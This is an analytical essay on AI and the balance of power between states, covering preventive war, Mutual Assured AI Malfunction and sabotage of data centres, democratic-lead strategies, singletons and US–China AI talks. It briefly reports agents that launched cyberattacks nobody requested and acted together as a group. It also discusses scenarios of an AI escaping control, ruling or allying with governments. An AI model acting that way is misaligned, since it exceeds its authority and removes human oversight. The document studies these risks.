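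Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The laggard would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 after the leader's next AI advance. War costs each side 15.

- Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to the laggard.
- Later, the leader could expect 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 from a war, so it would never concede more than 25 to avoid one.
- The laggard prefers 35 to 25, so it attacks.

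In general, waiting cannot satisfy the laggard if the drop in its chance of winning a war, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds the two sides' combined war costs. In this example, the drop multiplied by the stakes is 40, and the combined costs are 30.

A war that might turn nuclear could do damage worth 60 to each side. Attacking now would then be worth −10 to the laggard, so it would do better to give up the whole stake.

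If war would bring the laggard losses of 30, attacking now is worth 20 to it. If it waits, the leader would be willing to concede up to 40 but might concede nothing, because the laggard would by then lose more than it gained by fighting. The laggard's decision therefore depends on how much it trusts the leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accordingly consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit in advance to not using AGI for domination.

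The example leaves out concessions made before the shift. In the original version, fighting now is worth 35 to each side. The leader could give the laggard 40 immediately and keep 60, which would leave both better off than war. This works only if the leader can't take the concession back later. A copy of a powerful model is hard to take back, so it would work better than a promise to share the model's benefits, which the leader could easily break.

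The example also leaves out sabotage, which may tempt a state that would never start a war. Suppose an operation brings the saboteur a certain loss of 3 and has a 50% chance of preserving the present balance. It is worthwhile if the saboteur values that balance at more than 6. If the operation also has a 5% chance of starting a war that would bring a loss of 60, the expected loss rises by about 3, and the operation is still worthwhile if the balance is worth more than about 12.

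Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They consider what shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what downsides those measures would have, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their conclusion that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first mover's advantage lasts. Clark infers that convincing governments that AI is immensely powerful could make war more likely.

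Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A likely reason is that a state with the monopoly would have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. Truman's government had a similar option before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it decided against attacking the Soviet Union.

In 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former White House official, urged Washington to consider whether it could use espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war.

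### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states could be deterred from seeking AI dominance at all if they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

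Rivals would have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because that state could dominate everyone else if it controlled the technology, and everyone might die if it didn't. The huge data centres that train advanced models are also hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the superpowers' situation, whether or not they adopt it as a policy. In Waltz's theory, states restore the balance by arming or finding allies, whereas under MAIM they preserve it by weakening the leader.

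The proposed responses form an escalation ladder. They start with espionage and limited covert interference, rise to open attacks on AI facilities, and could end in wider hostilities. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to:

- tell each other which AI projects they would consider intolerable, and how they might respond
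- build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would read as preparation for a bid for dominance
- develop inspections and other checks that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer services.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff between states with second-strike capability. But under MAD states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it is finished. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

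### Red lines and reaction time

Hendrycks proposes intelligence recursion as one red line. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. If the recursion moved quickly, rivals might not identify it in time, and if AI took over research gradually, there might never be a clear moment to act. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

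Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If states still misunderstand each other, a mild act of sabotage can show a state that it has crossed a line.

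The reply is right that vague threats can deter, but the automation of research is gradual and so harder to recognize than a cyberattack that blacks out a country. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own acceleration threshold. It did not declare an intelligence recursion, and a foreign government could not easily have told how close the company was to one.

The answer about timing works only if the projections are right. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM needs a takeoff of intermediate speed. Rivals may miss a takeoff that is too fast, and one that is too slow may never give the leader an advantage worth attacking over.

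### Whether sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on AI projects would be nearly as reliable as nuclear retaliation. A state can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere, and it might eventually spread training across many sites. The victim might also not know who attacked it.

Abecassis expects sabotage mostly to cause delay. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both continued more slowly. Iraq is a worse precedent, because it secretly expanded its nuclear weapons work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

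Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI development is vulnerable today. Security at most laboratories is lax, chip supply chains are fragile, and protecting everything would take time and money that a competitor could spend on research. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't depend on attribution. A state may hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to sabotage, even if it would never learn who did it.

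This point about attribution works for the threat to destroy a project but not for the escalation ladder. A government can only take sabotage as a warning that it has gone too far if it knows that the damage was deliberate and who caused it. It could easily mistake an anonymous attack for an accident or the work of a third country.

Sabotage may work even if it only delays the leader. China is about seven months behind, so a six-month delay could erase most of the American lead. But repeated delays would require repeated attacks, each of which could start a war.

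Rivals might not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American statements as evidence that ambiguous threats work. If such threats work, they should also deter China from crippling an American AI project.

### Penalties and coercion

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an essay for the think tank RAND. They argued that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI programme and hope the sabotage fails, because it would lose much the same thing by stopping as it would if a rival destroyed the programme.

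Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat of sabotage would steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to divert resources to protection. If it kept going despite several warnings, its rivals would learn more about its intentions.

The best answer to the objection is that states need not give up AI altogether. Under MAIM, a state could keep improving medicines, factories and most of its software as long as it didn't attempt an intelligence recursion. If it did, an attack might destroy the computing power behind all those uses, and the state would then lose more than it would have given up by complying. This works only if the state believes that its rivals can recognise compliance and will leave its other projects alone.

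Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that stopping it is self-defence. That may be a fair moral judgment of a state that openly seeks domination, but it doesn't help much when a government says its laboratories are trying to cure diseases and its rival believes otherwise. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, as ideas about nuclear deterrence did, but an attack before then would look like ordinary aggression to its victim.

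### Visibility

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM's central weakness is the difficulty of observing rivals' AI progress. He says spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm or model design. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model developed for much less than leading American models cost.

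A state might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might overlook a breakthrough and react too late. Each side would have reasons to hide its progress, and spying meant to monitor a project could also help a state copy it.

Evidence from 2026 strengthens Arnold's case. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A rival that inferred progress from training compute could have seriously misjudged the company, and one that watched only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed important models. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, so large data centres remain worth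 watching, although their size doesn't reveal what is running inside them.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is partly right, because governments would misread each other anyway, but a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes a misreading much more harmful. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis notes that this plan is circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out their threats but are supposed to use those threats to obtain the inspections.

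### Vulnerable or protected data centres

Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, but several RAND researchers recommend protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and Mazarr would add formal promises not to strike first. In the sabotage example, suppose protection cuts the chance of success from one half to one tenth. An operation costing 3 is then worthwhile only if preserving the balance is worth more than 30, instead of 6.

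Protecting data centres from attack also carries risks. A rival that sees the defences being built may attack before they are finished, and once they are finished, it may be impossible for anyone to stop a sudden leap to superintelligence. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps. Protecting data centres is the safer choice if he is right, but if a sudden leap is possible, leaving them exposed at least gives rivals a chance to prevent it, provided they notice in time.

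Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more at about 25%. This comes from multiplying three personal estimates:

- 70% that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- 60% that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war.

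The first two estimates imply a 42% chance of sabotage on that scale. The 17% figure is the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. Delaney treats the estimates as largely independent but recognises that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

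## Should the leader seek dominance, or should power stay divided?

MAIM would keep power divided by making any bid for dominance dangerous. Some American writers would rather see the United States and its allies win outright. They expect AI to give somebody a decisive lead and think the world would be much worse off if a dictatorship got it.

### The case for a decisive democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could decide a war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He feared that China's government could make its dictatorship permanent if it gained such a lead.

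Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A state two years ahead can stop for six months to do this, but a state two months ahead would be overtaken. Once it was clear that it would win, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

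In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy for a group of countries. In this "entente", democracies would secure their chip supply, build AI quickly and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported them. Eventually the remaining adversaries would do better by accepting the same terms than by competing.

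The entente tries to make bandwagoning worthwhile. By Davidson's reasoning, the entente is also more likely than any single country to outgrow the rest of the world.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the project's supplies. The recommendation did not cover what the United States should do with AGI after acquiring it.

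Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. It also assumes that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that it would care about safety once it had won. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

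The timing of the offer also weakens it. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the winner of an AI race would have even less need to keep its promises.

### Amodei's change of pace

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI progress because AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

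Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. But he also thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. A lead of about seven months is too short for that, so the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too. It might gain some time if Chinese companies depend heavily on distilling American models, because they would then slow down when the Americans did.

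In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

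Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he objects to Amodei's claim that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A better model doesn't supply the factories, minerals or trained units that a drone force needs. China might lead in robotics while the United States led in military software, or the two might swap places every few months.

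This objection is strong, and it applies equally to the military superiority that Amodei's entente is supposed to gain. Amodei's best reply is that AI-driven research could turn a small lead into a large one. Bauschard also accuses him of assuming that AI will stay obedient under Chinese control. That is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes starts with the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run.

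### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race is dangerous for the United States because China might win, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of AI.

They also see risks of war beyond the usual worry about preventive attack. A state that is losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

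The worse a government thinks a rival's victory would be, the more risk of losing control of AI it can justify taking to prevent it. Suppose it values a loss of control at −100 and a rival's victory at −50, and racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. Racing then reduces the expected loss from a rival's victory by 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 15 percentage points. If the government instead values a rival's victory at −10, the limit is 3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will conclude that a double-digit risk is acceptable. The rival can make the same calculation, and if both race, each may again have a 50% chance of winning while the added risk of losing control remains.

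Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. They think American technology companies, which benefit from government support and light regulation, have done much to spread the idea that it is. But China could start racing if it believed that the United States was.

### Bostrom's singleton

A single world authority would have no rivals to race against. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom called this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of the world. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

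A singleton goes further than hegemony. The United States was a hegemon in the 1990s, but Russia and China still ran their own affairs and kept their nuclear weapons. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton or decide not to. States could also create one by treaty, even if none of them had such an advantage.

A singleton would end war between states and the arms races that come with it. It could also solve coordination problems, such as when every state wants limits on dangerous research but none will follow them alone. Waltz's theory would no longer apply, because there would be an authority above states.

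The danger of a singleton is that nobody outside could correct it. Other states destroyed Nazi Germany, and people in the Soviet bloc could see that life was better in the West. A world dictatorship with AI police would face no foreign armies and perhaps no successful revolts. Even a well-meaning singleton could be wrong about what is good for people and never discover it.

Dividing power is safer when a state's mistakes harm only its own people, but more dangerous when one state's mistake can kill everyone. Suppose ten independent powers each have a 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, so there would almost certainly be somewhere to flee to. If a single power with the same odds ruled the world, the chance of worldwide tyranny would be 10%. Now suppose instead that each power has a 1% chance of releasing an AI that destroys everyone.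 The chance of disaster is then about 10% with ten powers (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but 1% with a single world power.

Amodei's entente would not be a singleton as long as its members could still refuse each other. Refusing would be hard if one member owned nearly all the chips.

### Many AI systems and no single ruler

In a multipolar AI outcome, no single actor controls the decisive AI systems. On current figures, power would be split mostly between the United States and China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters (linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15%. Europe, India, Japan and others hope to do well in some part of the industry, but Segal doubts they could catch up if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

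Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI could consist of many systems rather than one agent with goals of its own. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", each system does a bounded task, such as designing a chip, with limited resources and a definite end. Some services would develop better services, so research could accelerate without any one system rebuilding itself. People could also use some services to check the work of others.

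Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because customers want whole jobs done. In the OpenAI incident, many agents acted together and some sacrificed themselves for the group, so dividing work among many systems doesn't guarantee that the systems will stay separate. Drexler's design also wouldn't divide power between countries if one state owned all the services.

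Competition could cause harm even if ownership is widely spread. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an economy where owners can copy digital workers cheaply. Wages fall towards the cost of running another copy, which is too little for a human to live on. Over time, competition might also favour minds that work but enjoy nothing, which could leave a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody to benefit from it.

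The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a related failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies replace their managers with AI one after another because automated companies make decisions faster. These companies trade more and more with each other until no human can follow what they are doing, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. Every system does the job its company gave it, and shutting one down leaves its business to the others.

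This can happen even if a company that insists on human review never changes its mind. If it grows at 5% a year and an automated rival that starts at the same size grows at 10%, the rival will account for about 72% of their combined output after twenty years.

One answer to Critch is that AI systems that really served their owners would warn them, and the owners could ask their government for a law against the practice. That might work within one country, but states have no government above them to pass such a law. Although a balance of power stops one state from dominating the others, two equal states could still both hand their armies and economies to AI. The balance may even encourage this, because each state will fear falling behind if it keeps humans in charge.

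### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could become powerful enough to destroy its rivals' independence and still convince them that it wouldn't. They call this restraint, and argue that it is plausible enough to weigh against the other options because it could make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, though they don't claim it is the best one.

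Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. First, a large shift in power makes today's penalties too small to deter a government from breaking the promise. If the United States would lose 50 units of reputation by breaking its word and gain 1,000 units by dominating everyone, even an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later. Second, intentions can change. A president may be sincere, but a successor may not be, and overwhelming power could change the president's own mind.

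Public promises are especially weak here. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, and other countries could punish the United States only if they still had some power over it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it.

Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy the rival. The combined chance is 10%, so if the rival values its independence at 100, its expected loss from waiting is 10. An attack that would remove the danger at an expected loss of 8 then looks worthwhile. If American restraint cuts the last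 estimate from 40% to 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 5, and the rival does better to wait. The promise of restraint also needs to hold only until the rival catches up.

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing the rules on who in government can use the most powerful systems. These measures would take few resources, but rivals would need a way to check them, because a developer can train a rule back out of a model.

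### RAND's two strategies

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on trust. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This may be enough if no lead can be decisive. But if a lead can be decisive, a leader that is hard to attack and has promised nothing will look very threatening, so Rideout would work better alongside restraint.

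Another RAND paper, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy because nobody yet knows which approach is best. The United States would invest in AI safety, tools for monitoring AI development and verifying agreements, modernised security agencies, and emergency plans. It could later choose among seven strategies.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes sense |
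|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others' | A decisive advantage is possible and can last |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group including China | Rivals can cooperate |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and recovery plans | People and advanced AI can coexist |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set limits | Rivals can agree on restraint |
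| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Foreign programmes can be suppressed |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements so that some people survive | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets develop AI quickly | Limiting AI is more dangerous than AI itself |

RAND's strategists classify dominance under "coexistence", which refers to coexistence between people and AI, not peace between rival states.

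Keeping every option open is sensible while so much is uncertain, but some options won't stay available. A moratorium gets harder as more companies learn to build dangerous systems. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether a state is pursuing dominance or only keeping that option open. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration.

### The Trump–Xi statements

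The United States and China have started to talk about joint limits. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese version of the announcement just uses "AI".

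At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Washington had tightened controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the gap between the two leaders' positions on the same day.

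The leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new commitment will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful under any of the strategies above. Nothing announced so far would slow either country's research.

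There may be room for more cooperation between the United States and China. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but that people in China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of the idea without rejecting it.

### Companies and AI systems as actors

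Balance-of-power theory treats states as the actors that matter, but private companies hold most of the key AI capabilities. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than governments do, and Segal thinks a company that achieved superintelligence could use it to seize power.

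Companies can therefore change the balance between states for their own reasons. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the average American lead, although its American competitors do not have to wait.

States still have ways to control companies. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Patell and Guest add that governments can buy what companies build, and rival states may not distinguish a company from its government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power. Balance of power theory can account for companies that act as arms of a state, but it explains little about a company that escapes its government's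 control.

An AI outside human control would be even harder to fit into the theory. A state that gained a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy under its own rule, but Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself might end up ruling. It would have no territory to invade and could copy itself to other countries. Walt's theory implies that states would unite against such a threat, but the AI could offer to help weak governments dominate the others, and some might side with it.

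No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues think even competitors should share safety methods. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Alignment methods are riskier to share, because an AI that follows orders more reliably is also more useful to an army.
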